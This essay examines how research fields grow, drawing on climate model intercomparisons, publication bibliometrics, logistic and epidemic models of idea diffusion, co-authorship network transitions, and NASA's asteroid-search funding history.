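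In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, still gave the likely range as 1.5 to 4.5°C. In 2021 it put the "very likely" range at 2 to 5°C. Later work provided much stronger evidence for the estimate, but uncertainty about clouds kept it from becoming much more precise. The size of a research community is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it will narrow its main uncertainty.

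### Counting the groups

Until the end of the 1980s, modellers compared their results only in isolated studies. An important 1989 study applied the same change in sea surface temperature to 14 models from seven countries. The results agreed well for clear skies, but the models' sensitivity varied by as much as a factor of three when clouds were included.

The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) made such comparisons routine from 1990. Each group simulated the years 1979 to 1988 with the same observed sea temperatures, sea ice and CO2, and submitted its results in a standard format. In *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020) count 31 participating groups by 1995, nearly every group in the world that modelled the global atmosphere. AMIP's successor, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), started in the mid-1990s and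 covers models that include an ocean. In CMIP's second phase, the groups raised CO2 in their models by 1% a year, which doubles it in about 70 years.

| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 1 group | Phillips's experiment at Princeton |
| Mid-1960s | 3 groups | The main American programmes |
| 1979 | 2 models | The most complete models, compared by the Charney panel |
| 1989 | 14 models | The cloud comparison |
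| 1990 | 4 groups | Contributors to the first IPCC report |
| 1995 | 31 groups | AMIP, atmosphere only |
| Late 1990s | About 25 groups | Early CMIP, atmosphere and ocean |
| 2004–07 | 17 groups | CMIP3, for the IPCC's 2007 report |
| 2018 | 33 groups | CMIP6, from 16 countries |

These figures are not directly comparable, because each project involved different tasks and fewer groups took on the harder ones. An extension of CMIP's second phase that required more detailed data received only 12 complete sets. Even so, the number of groups able to take part in the leading comparison hardly changed between 1995 and 2018. (The organisers skipped CMIP4 to match the numbering of the IPCC's reports; CMIP7 is the current phase.)

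The groups became much larger. AIP describes national institutes where hundreds of people look after one family of models. More importantly, people no longer had to build a model to do research with one. NCAR published its model's source code and a user's guide in 1983, so outside groups could run it on their own machines. CMIP3 later gave any researcher or student access to the output of all the participating models. By 2007 more than 1,000 scientists had used the archive.

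Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue that open data has widened the gap between people who develop models and people who use them. Many users, they say, treat the models as black boxes, so their studies do little to improve them. That is a fair concern about quality, but sharing data largely removed the limit that supercomputers had placed on the field's growth. In 1965 a newcomer needed months of time on a rare machine, but by 2007 a doctoral student could download the results.

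### Did publications take off in 1988?

In June 1988, during a heat wave and drought in much of the United States, Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. Later that year two United Nations agencies founded the IPCC. Khojasteh (2024) calls its founding a pivotal moment in building knowledge about the climate. If these events set off the field's growth, the number of publications should have started to rise faster soon afterwards.

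At first sight they did. Callaghan, Minx and Forster (2020), in *A Topography of Climate Change Research*, counted climate change papers in the Web of Science database for each IPCC assessment period. Dividing by the number of years gives an annual average, and comparing the midpoints of successive periods gives a doubling time:

| Period | Papers | Average per year | Doubling time since previous period |
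|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–89 | 1,167 | 292 | – |
| 1990–94 | 8,539 | 1,708 | 1.8 years |
| 1995–2000 | 21,716 | 3,619 | 5.1 years |
| 2001–06 | 38,750 | 6,458 | 7.2 years |
| 2007–13 | 134,413 | 19,202 | 4.1 years |
| 2014–18 | 201,606 | 40,321 | 5.6 years |

A change in the database, rather than a response to Hansen and the IPCC, probably explains most of the sixfold jump after 1989. Callaghan and colleagues reused the search terms from *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics* (2016), in which Haunschild, Bornmann and Marx found a similar step between 1990 and 1991. The Web of Science generally has no abstracts for papers published before 1991, so a search of abstracts misses most earlier papers that don't mention climate change in the title or keywords. Haunschild and colleagues warn that searches for those years often find only about a tenth as many papers.

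Stanhill (2001), in *The growth of climate change science*, avoided this problem by using a different source, the abstract journal of the American Meteorological Society. He found 7,000 abstracts in total, with a doubling time of 11 years. An earlier count of his, which AIP cites, rose from 76 papers in 1975 to 447 in 1997, or about 8% a year. AIP describes the increase from 1975 as a fairly smooth exponential. (It also gives 7,000 as the number of papers published in 2000 alone, which looks like a misreading of Stanhill's total, since annual output would have had to grow almost sixteenfold in three years.)

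Growth was therefore under way about 13 years before Hansen's testimony, and the one series that covers the period consistently shows no sharp bend in 1988. However, that series is narrow. Haunschild and colleagues criticise Stanhill for relying on a single meteorological source, which would miss many of the biologists, engineers and economists who took up the subject later. They found that the annual output of climate change papers rose tenfold between 1991 and 2010, doubling every 5.7 years, while output across the whole database only doubled. The share of papers on climate change therefore rose fivefold, or by almost 9% a year. The events of 1988 may have helped to draw in these other disciplines, but this can't be tested with a database that has a break in 1991.

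The fastest reliably measured growth in the table came much later, between the periods 2001–06 and 2007–13. Haunschild and colleagues found that research on adapting to climate change, reducing it and assessing its risks was almost insignificant until 2004 and then grew exponentially. Much of the later increase therefore came from people who accepted the physics and studied its consequences. Some may only have changed their vocabulary, since researchers in neighbouring disciplines often relate their work to climate change when it is mainly about something else.

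The latest figures depend just as much on definitions. The newsletter article *The overwhelming growth of climate change science* reports more than 14,000 peer-reviewed climate science studies a year, based on Khojasteh's data. That is about a third of Callaghan and colleagues' annual average for 2014–18, so the two figures can't be measuring the same thing. Similarly, Carbon Brief's *The most cited climate change papers* found almost 120,000 papers in the Scopus database by June 2015, while Callaghan and colleagues' data already included more than 200,000 by the end of 2013.

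The number of scientists grew quickly too. One estimate from 1989 put full-time researchers on the physical side of climate change at 200 to 300 worldwide, and a 2015 survey identified about 4,000 members of the climate science community. Starting from 250, the number doubled every six and a half years, though the two sources may have defined the field differently.

### Computers, weather services and politics

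The computing power available to modellers increased by a factor of thousands between the mid-1950s and the mid-1970s. Without that increase, neither of the models that the Charney panel compared could have been built. But faster computers don't explain who paid for the work, or why modellers turned to global warming.

At first, weather services and the armed forces funded climate modelling. Generals wanted better forecasts, and von Neumann worried that the Soviet Union might learn to use the weather as a weapon. Forecasting also attracted funding for much of what climate modellers needed later. By the 1970s, forecasts up to three days ahead were accurate enough to be economically important, which helped to justify a worldwide network of weather observations. The British climate model grew out of the Met Office's forecasting work, with early funding from military agencies worried about climatic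 warfare. With this support, climate modelling could develop for two decades without anyone having to persuade a funder that global warming was dangerous.

It is harder to credit the heat wave and Hansen's testimony with the field's growth. They were a focusing event for the public, but many of his colleagues were unconvinced. A meeting of climate experts in 1989 concluded that nobody could yet confidently attribute the recent warming to the greenhouse effect. Better evidence for the models came after Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991. Hansen's group predicted how much the volcano's haze would cool different parts of the atmosphere, and by 1995 measurements had confirmed the predictions.

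The events of 1988 could have affected climate research most through its funding. Concern about warming rose steeply in the 1980s, but AIP found no exceptional increase in money for climate research during that decade, when most industrialised countries held their research spending flat. By the end of the 1990s the world was spending an estimated $3 billion to $4 billion a year on climate research. Britain turned its climate modelling programme into the Hadley Centre in 1990, with support from environmental agencies. The timing suggests that political concern after 1988 contributed to the expansion, but without annual budgets from before and after that year it is impossible to say how much.

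The IPCC had a clearer effect on how modellers worked. They timed their projects to its deadlines, and from CMIP3 onwards they designed the main model comparisons partly to supply its reports. CMIP5 took so much computing and staff time that it delayed other research at the modelling centres. Haunschild and colleagues suggest that the reports may also have caused the exponential growth in papers, by drawing attention to climate change and showing where more research was needed. This is plausible for the later, broader growth, but the IPCC doesn't fund research, and modelling groups had to get money for its comparisons from national governments or do the work in their own time. Modelling also helped bring about the IPCC, since governments would have had much less reason to create it if modellers had not already agreed that warming was likely.

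### Can a field this large shrink?

Annual output was still growing in 2018, but the pace had eased. According to AIP, output doubled about every five years until around 2010, and the increase since then has been steep but linear. Such a slowdown is normal as a field matures. Deliberate cuts by a major funder are a different kind of threat, and the United States is a recent test case.

In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed hundreds of NOAA employees and asked Congress to abolish the agency's research office, which runs GFDL. In December the administration announced that it would break up NCAR. Congress kept the NOAA office in the budget it passed in January 2026. GFDL and NCAR, two of the three groups that founded the field, came under threat within a year because both depend on the US government.

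Earlier setbacks suggest that the number of papers would be slow to reflect the damage. Output kept growing through the flat budgets of the 1980s and in the 1990s, when weather instrument networks declined in many parts of the world. Researchers can keep publishing for years from existing data and models, so jobs and observations are better early indicators than papers.

The field is also less American than it was. US researchers contributed to about 37% of the climate change papers that Haunschild and colleagues found for 1980–2012, and about a quarter of the respondents to the 2015 survey worked in the United States or Canada. Even if the American part of the field shrank severely, most of the world's climate scientists would keep their jobs. Reactor safety research was more exposed to an American decline in the 1980s, when US government research on it fell by more than half in five years.

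But a head count understates the possible loss. NCAR's community model, which has well over a million lines of code, is the first choice for many small research groups that could never build their own. The code is public, so other institutes could keep using it if NCAR closed. To keep improving it, they would have to hire people who know how its parts interact, and modellers still learn that mostly by working on the model.

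## Growth laws from 1961

Smooth growth curves, such as the one for climate change papers, have led several researchers to propose that fields grow by regular laws, whatever their subject. If such laws exist, a few years of data on a young field should be enough to calculate its later size, and events such as Three Mile Island should have little effect on its growth.

### Price's prediction

The best-known growth law comes from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who taught mathematics in Singapore in the late 1940s. According to Discover's *The science of science*, he kept a run of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* in his bedroom while the university waited for its new library. He stacked the volumes by decade, starting from 1665, and saw that the heights of the stacks grew exponentially. He presented the finding in 1950 and developed it in two books, *Science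 Since Babylon* (1961) and *Little Science, Big Science* (1963).

Price proposed a "fundamental law" that the number of journals doubles every 10 to 15 years. In *Science's Go-Go Growth*, Pendlebury explains that the law seemed to hold from the early eighteenth century to the early 1960s. According to the foreword to a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, science as a whole grew by five orders of magnitude in three centuries. That is 16.6 doublings, or one every 18 years. This is slower than Price's law for journals but close to the 17.3-year doubling time that Bornmann and colleagues later found for publications.

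Price knew that exponential growth could not continue forever, since the number of scientists was growing faster than the number of people. He expected the growth to become logistic.

Science as a whole shows no sign of reaching its ceiling, and annual output is still growing by almost 5% a year. Wagner and Kim, in an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship, concluded that publications were still growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction. Price's argument shows only that growth must stop eventually, so it is little help in predicting when. Single fields have far fewer potential recruits and should reach their ceilings sooner, so they are better for testing the idea.

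### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

In exponential growth, a field of N researchers gains rN new ones per year. The logistic curve multiplies this by the fraction of the ceiling K that is still unfilled:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

If the field starts with N0 researchers, the solution is

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1)e^(−rt))

While N is small compared with K, the term in brackets in the first equation is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The field adds the most people per year when it reaches half its ceiling, and by then its percentage growth rate has fallen by half.

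Suppose a field starts with 10 researchers and r is 0.4, which means about 49% growth in the first year. After five years, e^(−rt) is 0.135. With a ceiling of 1,000, the field then has 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.135) researchers, or about 70. With a ceiling of 10,000, it has 10,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.135), or about 73.

| Years | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69 | 73 | 74 |
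| 10 | 355 | 518 | 546 |
| 15 | 803 | 2,877 | 4,034 |
| 20 | 968 | 7,490 | 29,810 |

After five years the two fields differ by only four people, fewer than a forecaster would miss by overlooking one small laboratory. Even a perfect count would not show which ceiling a field has, because a field with the lower ceiling and a growth rate of 0.41 would also have about 73 researchers. Yet by year 15 one field is more than three times the size of the other.

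At ten years, when the gap between the two fields looks informative, the smaller one has already passed a third of its ceiling. It reaches half its ceiling after 11.5 years, and the larger one does so after 17.3 years. In practice, forecasters can estimate a ceiling only once growth has clearly begun to slow, so any S-curve drawn through the early years of a field, including AI safety, depends on a guess about the ceiling, K.

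The choice of curve is uncertain too. The logistic curve is symmetric, so growth slows in the same way as it sped up, but real fields may not follow this pattern. *Publication growth in science* mentions several rival models and adds that none is generally accepted.

### Ideas as infections

The logistic curve doesn't explain why anyone joins a field. In 1964 the mathematician William Goffman and the physician Vaun Newill, both at Western Reserve University, proposed that ideas spread through a population much as diseases do. Harmon (2008), in *Remembering William Goffman*, describes the parallel: "infectives" work on an idea, "susceptibles" might take it up, and "removals" have dropped out. A journal article can carry the idea to people who never meet its author, as a mosquito carries malaria.

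In the simplest standard version, a fixed population of N people consists of S susceptibles, I active researchers and R who have left:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The contact rate β is the number of people an active researcher would recruit per year if everyone else were still susceptible. It combines how often researchers meet potential recruits with how often a meeting leads to recruitment. The recovery rate γ is the rate at which active researchers stop publishing on the topic, so they stay active for 1/γ years on average. Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproductive number, R0, which is how many people a typical researcher in a new field recruits before leaving.

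For example, suppose each researcher recruits 0.8 people a year and stays for five years, so that γ is 0.2 and R0 is 4. The number of active researchers rises while βS/N is greater than γ, which here means while more than a quarter of the population is still susceptible. The field peaks once three-quarters of its potential recruits have joined, and then shrinks.

If nobody ever leaves, γ is zero and S equals N − I. The second equation then becomes dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N), which is the logistic curve with N as its ceiling. In the epidemic model, this ceiling is the number of people who could ever take an interest, which nobody can count in advance.

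Goffman tested the approach in 1966 on research into mast cells, immune cells that play a part in allergies. He used a complete bibliography of the subject from 1877 to 1963, compiled by the stress researcher Hans Selye. Goffman counted each author as infective from their first paper until a year after their last. Output was small and sporadic until the Second World War, then rose to what he considered an epidemic. He projected that it would keep growing well into the future.

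Biologists still study mast cells actively, so the projection seems to have been broadly right, but it was easy to get right because all of science was expanding, and a field could grow for decades just by keeping its share. Harmon, whose dissertation Goffman supervised and who clearly admires the work, gives no peak date or predicted number of authors to check. Goffman's definition also made a recent decline hard to see, because a bibliography that ended in 1963 could not show whether someone who published in 1962 had left the field for good or was writing their next paper.

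In 1971 Goffman applied the theory to symbolic logic and found peaks in publication in 1907, 1932 and 1957. These two equal intervals are weak evidence for a 25-year cycle, which would put the next peak in 1982, and the earlier peaks, in 1867, 1877 and 1892, were 10 and 15 years apart. Goffman found no predictable pattern in how researchers moved between the subject's seven sub-fields.

Equations of this kind also work badly for very small groups. Vitanov and Ausloos (2012), in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion*, recommend them only where random fluctuations are insignificant, and otherwise prefer models that give probabilities. In a field of ten people, one retirement or one new student changes the growth rate substantially.

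### Feynman diagrams

Researchers rarely fitted epidemic models to detailed data before *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005) studied the spread of Feynman diagrams, drawings that physicists use to organise calculations about particles. The historian David Kaiser, a member of the team, had used letters, lecture notes and interviews to reconstruct who learned the technique from whom. The team then searched the main physics journals page by page and counted authors who used the diagrams, from 1949 to 1954 in the United States and Japan and from 1952 to 1959 in the Soviet Union.

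More than 80% of the early adopters in each country were graduate students or postdocs, and nearly all had interacted with other users in person before publishing. This resembles early climate modelling, where experienced modellers also taught newcomers directly.

The team fitted three models. The first was the one above, with new recruits and departures added. The second replaced recovery with a period of training before people could publish, and the third also included sceptics, who could win over susceptibles just as adopters could. For the United States, the first model missed each data point by an average of 2.8 authors, the second by 2.0 and the third by 1.5. But the third model has twelve adjustable numbers, including the starting size of each group, and a model with that many will usually fit a smooth curve better than a simpler model, whether or not its mechanism is right.

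The estimates also depended heavily on the choice of model. For Japan, the average estimate of R0 was 17 in the first model, 105 in the second and 65 in the third. The ranking of the countries was more stable, with Japan always first. Historical evidence supports this ranking. Japanese physicists had founded a new theory group with its own newsletter, and a rapidly expanding university system spread the group's members around the country. The second model put the training period in Japan and the Soviet Union at well under a year, though most of the adopters were students who had trained for several years.

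The most important result for forecasting is that the third model fitted six years of data about equally well whether adopters or sceptics would eventually win. Bettencourt and colleagues allowed only solutions in which adopters won because they knew that the diagrams had become a standard tool, which a physicist with the same model and data in 1954 could not have known.

### Prions and bird flu

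*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) covered six fields, two of which concerned emerging dangers. One was prions, misfolded proteins that cause scrapie in sheep and "mad cow disease", and the other was H5N1, a type of bird flu that can infect people. The remaining four were carbon nanotubes, quantum computing and two theories about the early universe, cosmological inflation and cosmic strings.

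Their model adds a group E, for people in training, and a rate Λ at which new susceptibles arrive. Leaving out a term for repeated contact during training, which turned out to matter mainly for prions, the equations are:

dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE

dI/dt = κE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Training takes 1/κ years on average. For prions, H5N1 and cosmic strings, a fixed number of arrivals per year fitted better than a number proportional to N. The best fits gave these values:

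| Field | Contact rate β (per year) | Training (years) | Active period (years) | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prions and scrapie | 0.69 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1.47 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 0.99 | 2.0 | 10 | 9.7 |
| Quantum computing | 3.78 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.45 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Cosmological inflation | 13.41 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 64 |

The curves follow the data closely in all six fields, and some of the fitted values are plausible. Contact rates are highest in the two purely theoretical fields and lowest in the mainly experimental ones, presumably because it is easier to take up a pencil-and-paper method than to equip a laboratory. Other values are hard to believe, such as those that imply people typically trained for four years to study cosmic strings and stopped after seven months.

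The curves also show cumulative numbers of authors, which makes a close fit less impressive. A cumulative count can never fall, and it smooths out much of the yearly variation that a model would otherwise have to fit.

The model also leaves out events, which is a larger problem for research on risks. Serious research on H5N1 began after doctors in Hong Kong identified the first human cases in 1997, and it accelerated with new outbreaks in the years before the study. Prion research grew rapidly after the biochemist Stanley Prusiner and colleagues identified prions as the cause of scrapie in 1982, and the British mad cow scare raised its profile about a decade later. By the late 1990s, the field was short of money and had begun to slow. In the equations, all this growth comes from contact between scientists and a steady supply of recruits. But if thousands of virologists turned to H5N1 because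 of the same news reports, without meeting anyone in the field, the number of authors could follow a similar curve. Bettencourt and colleagues accept that they would need more data, such as records of doctoral theses, to tell whether a field grew by attracting newcomers or by converting scientists who were already available.

They fitted every curve after the fact, to all the data they had. This helped them fit the curve for quantum computing, where interest stayed low for more than twenty years before it grew rapidly. The basic model could not reproduce such a long delay, so they set the supply of new recruits to start in 1990, a date they could choose only because they already knew about the boom.

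Their model produced two projections that later data could contradict. It projected that carbon nanotube research would start to level off over the next decade or so, and that quantum computing would show some saturation within 5 to 10 years, or by about 2018. Quantum computing is a much larger field today than it was in 2008, with big research teams at companies such as Google and IBM, which suggests that the second projection was wrong or at least far too early. The team offered both projections as extrapolations and, unlike some later forecasters, did not hold back recent years of data to test the method.

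The same study found a more regular relationship between authors and papers. In each field, the number of new papers per year was proportional to the number of new authors raised to a fixed power. For quantum computing after its take-off, the power was 1.37, so twice as many new authors came with about 2.6 times as many papers. For prions it was 0.78, so twice as many authors came with only 1.7 times as many papers. Counting papers would therefore exaggerate the growth of quantum computing and understate that of prion research.

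### When scattered groups join up

A field can also change in structure as it grows. Bettencourt and Kaiser mapped co-authorship in eight fields in *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (2008), and published the work with Jasleen Kaur in 2009. In a new field, small groups work separately. As the field forms, these groups merge until chains of co-authors connect most authors in a single network.

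A few people can cause this change. If a field consists of four laboratories, each with five researchers who publish only with one another, the largest connected group contains a quarter of the field. A postdoc who moves from the first laboratory to the second and publishes in both raises that share to half, and two more such moves can connect all 20 people. Bettencourt and Kaiser suspect that postdocs provide many of these links, since they change institutions every few years.

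They measured the process by comparing the number of co-author links with the number of authors:

links = A × (authors)^α

If α is above 1, the average number of co-authors per person rises as the field grows. For cosmological inflation α was 1.38, so each doubling of the field raised that average by 30%. For prions it was 1.12, a rise of 9% per doubling. Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature, had an α of 0.99 and never formed a single large network, despite 871 publications and 1,637 authors. The H5N1 data contained fewer authors, so size alone does not explain whether groups merge. Bettencourt and Kaiser argue that researchers need shared concepts and methods before they can collaborate widely, and that cold fusion researchers never had them.

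Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, extended the analysis to nine fields, without cold fusion. They compared the merger to a phase transition in physics, such as the boiling of a liquid. Different liquids boil at different temperatures, but some of their properties change in the same way close to the boiling point. In the same sense, fields merge at different sizes but may follow a common pattern as they do so. If k is the average number of co-authors and k_c its value when the groups merge, the distance from the transition is

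τ = k/k_c − 1

Just past the transition, the share of authors in the largest group grew roughly as the square root of τ. The links between groups also looked alike, with a few people joining tight clusters into chains. But Bettencourt and Kaiser call the evidence for a universal law only suggestive, and note that data from most of the fields were limited and noisy near the transition.

The size at which fields merged varied enormously:

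| Field | Authors at the transition |
|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 18 |
| Prions and scrapie | 61 |
| Cosmological inflation | 114 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 157 |
| Quantum computing | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 228 |
| String theory | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 6,285 |

The median is 171, which roughly agrees with earlier estimates. Price (1965) found that papers cite one another in clumps that correspond to about 100 authors, give or take a factor of two, and Kuhn expected research communities of a similar size. But the range is 18 to 6,285, so the median is of little use for predicting when a particular field will merge.

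The figure for H5N1 is the least reliable, because in such a small field a single paper with a dozen authors would create a dominant group. The author counts are also puzzling. The 2008 report lists 1,281 H5N1 authors up to 2005, while the 2015 paper lists 66,629 up to 2011, which is hard to explain unless the second search covered far more than H5N1. For carbon nanotubes, the count fell from 25,464 to 4,190, although the later data cover six more years. Yet α is the same in both works, 1.05 for H5N1 and 1.17 for nanotubes. Perhaps the 2015 analysis reused the older networks and its summary table describes other data.

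Part of the pattern may also come from the growth of teams across science, since longer author lists create more links per person even if the ideas in a field are no more unified than before. Bettencourt and Kaiser expect the transition to be necessary for a successful field but not sufficient, because collections as broad as the whole arXiv can go through similar ones. A merger could help to show that a scattered subject has become a community, but not how large that community will get. Bettencourt and Kaiser also thought it probably impossible to recognise a new field from its very first papers without knowing what came later.

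### Rise and fall on arXiv

The largest test of a common growth curve used about 1.5 million arXiv papers up to 2018. Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, treated each of the archive's 175 subject tags as a field and calculated its share of all papers in each year. They then fitted a Gumbel curve, which rises quickly to a peak and declines more slowly. If p is the time of the peak and w sets the width of the curve, its height at time t is

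G(t) = (1/w) × e^(−z) × e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − p)/w

A field with a width of five years has about 1% of its peak share ten years before the peak and 49% five years before. It has 69% five years after the peak and 32% ten years after.

Singh and colleagues included only fields with at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and at least three years of data on each side of that peak. Only 72 of the 175 fields qualified, and the curve fitted 66 of them well, which is 92% of the fields tested but 38% of all the fields on arXiv. They acknowledge that requiring a single peak limits their sample. The requirement also affects their main conclusion, that fields consistently rise and fall, because it excluded every field that was still rising.

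The statistical test was also lenient. A field passed if its data did not differ significantly from the curve, and such a test can easily miss moderate differences when it has only a few decades of annual figures.

Some of the falls in share may be due more to arXiv's growth than to changes in the fields. The archive began with physics and later attracted many computer scientists, and its total output grew by about 12% a year, doubling every six years. A branch of physics that grew by 8% a year would have lost almost 4% of its share annually, even as more people worked on it.

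Singh and colleagues also compared papers from different stages of a field's life. Papers from the earliest stage had two authors on average, compared with 4.5 in late decline. The early authors had published across 17 subject tags over their careers, compared with eight for the late authors. This agrees with Klavans and colleagues' account of graphene, in which a new field first draws people from neighbouring topics. The early authors also tended to be near the start of their publishing careers, as the first users of Feynman diagrams were. However, anyone who posted papers in arXiv's first years would look like a beginner in these data.

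Even so, the curve is not a forecasting tool for a field that is still growing. Singh and colleagues fixed the peak of each fitted curve at the peak in the data, so the date of the peak was an input to the calculation. Forecasting a growing field would require guessing that date, the width of the curve and the field's total lifetime output. A wrong guess might go unnoticed for years, because early growth can fit a narrow curve that peaks in a few years about as well as a wide one that peaks much later and higher.

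## Asteroid impacts and nuclear war from 1980

Mathematical models of how fields grow, such as Goffman's, have no term for who pays the researchers. Two small fields with a common origin show how much the source of funding can matter. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists reported that a layer of clay from when the dinosaurs died out contained far more iridium than ordinary rock. Iridium is scarce in the Earth's crust but more common in meteorites. The team proposed that an asteroid about 10 km wide had hit the Earth and thrown up enough dust to block the sunlight and stop plants from growing.

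The Alvarez hypothesis made the threat of asteroids to humanity credible. It also led atmospheric scientists to calculate how dust from a large impact would affect the climate, and some of them soon studied the smoke from a nuclear war. In *Earth in Flames*, Robock (2025) and his colleague Brian Toon still use the fate of the dinosaurs to warn about nuclear weapons. But the two fields had very different sponsors. The US Congress gave NASA targets for finding asteroids, whereas much of the independent work on preventing nuclear war came to rely on a single foundation.

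### Looking for the largest asteroids

A few astronomers were searching for near-Earth asteroids before 1980. A survey at Palomar Observatory in California began in the early 1970s, when astronomers worldwide were finding about one a year. In 1989 the asteroid Asclepius passed close to Earth, and the next year Congress asked NASA to study the danger. NASA's *The Spaceguard Survey*, completed in 1992 under the astronomer David Morrison, called for a comprehensive search and a detailed analysis of the orbits of the objects it found.

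Hardly anyone was available to search for dangerous asteroids. Morrison once remarked that on a typical night more people worked behind the counter of a local McDonald's than searched the world's skies for them. Astronomy (2004) repeated the remark and added that it was no longer true, though the magazine's list of search teams was still short.

In July 1994, fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark scars that amateurs could see through small telescopes. That year, the House of Representatives asked NASA in a bill to look for asteroids more than 1 km wide, which could cause a global catastrophe. NASA began the search in 1998, with the goal of finding 90% of them. The goal seems to have rested on the House request and NASA's own commitment, so Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi* probably overstates its status by calling it a legal requirement from Congress.

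The search cost NASA only $3 million to $5 million a year, and astronomers reached the goal in about 2010. Grav, Mainzer and colleagues (2023) report in *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* that the number of near-Earth asteroids discovered per year rose from 27 in 1992 to 485 in 2002. That is growth of 33% a year, or a doubling every 2.4 years. Electronic cameras were replacing photographic film during the same period, so we can't tell from these two counts whether the comet, the 1998 goal or the new cameras contributed most to the growth.

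Astronomers discovered near-Earth asteroids faster than they studied them. By the end of 1999 they knew of 826 but had measured the size and reflectivity of only 63, according to *Space-Based Infrared Near-Earth Asteroid Survey Simulation*. The share measured peaked at about 35% in the mid-1980s and then fell to about 7%. Discovery counts therefore make the research community's growth look faster than it was.

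### A mandate without money

In December 2004, early calculations gave the asteroid Apophis a chance of almost 3% of hitting the Earth in 2029. Later observations ruled this out. A year after the scare, Congress passed the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020.

Finding asteroids of at least 140 metres was much harder than finding those of at least 1 km. At the same distance, a 140-metre asteroid is about 51 times fainter than an equally reflective 1 km one, because the light an asteroid reflects is proportional to the square of its width. There are also about 25,000 asteroids of at least 140 metres, compared with fewer than a thousand of at least 1 km. At the same speed and density, the 140-metre asteroid would hit with about 1/364 of the energy, which is proportional to the cube of the width,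 but it could still devastate a region.

Congress provided no money for the search. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) shows that NASA spent less than $4 million a year on it for about five years after the law, less than its headquarters spent on staff travel. The table combines Dreier's figures with later budgets and with Grav and colleagues' counts. The spacecraft column covers DART, a test of asteroid deflection, and NEO Surveyor, a space telescope. The last column uses brightness as a stand-in for size.

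| Year | Total budget ($ million) | Spacecraft | Everything else | Asteroids found | Probably 140 m or wider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.8 | 897 | 496 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 0 | 20.4 | 991 | 495 |
| 2013 | 20.5 | 0 | 20.5 | 1,029 | 511 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 0 | 40.5 | 1,480 | 659 |
| 2016 | 50.0 | 6.4 | 43.6 | 1,874 | 738 |
| 2019 | 157.0 | 98.0 | 59.0 | 2,438 | 756 |
| 2022 | about 150 | – | – | 3,189 | 729 |
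| 2024 | 296.7 | 255.7 | 41.0 | – | – |

(Budgets are for US fiscal years, which start the previous October.)

The first two large budget increases had more to do with human spaceflight than with protecting the Earth. In early 2010 the Obama administration cancelled NASA's programme to return to the Moon and made asteroids a possible destination for astronauts. In the same budget request it asked for a fivefold increase in funding for the asteroid search, which took full effect in 2012. The budget then doubled in 2014, when NASA wanted to find a small asteroid that a robot could move into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. NASA cited human spaceflight in both requests. Dreier also gives some credit to a 2010 report by the National Research Council, which set out what a larger budget could achieve.

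Dreier points out that the White House had finalised its request to double the budget before the Chelyabinsk explosion, the obvious alternative explanation for the 2014 increase. In February 2013 an 18-metre asteroid exploded over this Russian city with the force of about 30 atomic bombs and injured more than 1,000 people. Funding was flat in the 2015 budget, the first that officials could have planned entirely after the explosion.

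The next increase paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which Congress began funding before NASA had formally proposed the mission. Dreier thinks this was probably because the Maryland laboratory managing it had no other planetary mission lined up. In September 2022 the spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

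The 2005 law had its greatest effect on the NEO Surveyor telescope. The telescope's team had repeatedly lost NASA's competition for scientific missions, partly because the telescope's main purpose was to find hazards. In 2020 NASA's auditors recommended that the agency request the money to meet the law's target, and NASA agreed. According to the National Space Society, an advocacy group, NASA nevertheless cut the project's funding by more than 30% in 2022. Congress then ordered the agency to proceed and to report every year until it had found 90% of the objects. By 2024 the telescope was receiving $255.7 million, most of the planetary defence budget.

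| Increase | Earlier event | Earlier mandate | Most direct reason for the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search begins, 1998 | Shoemaker-Levy 9, 1994 | House request, 1994 | NASA's goal for 1 km asteroids |
| To $20 million, 2012 | Apophis scare, 2004 | 2005 law | Possible astronaut visit to an asteroid |
| To $40 million, 2014 | Chelyabinsk, too late to affect the request | 2005 law | Plan to move an asteroid |
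| To $157 million, 2019 | None | 2005 law | DART |
| To $297 million, 2024 | None | 2005 law, reinforced in 2022 | NEO Surveyor |

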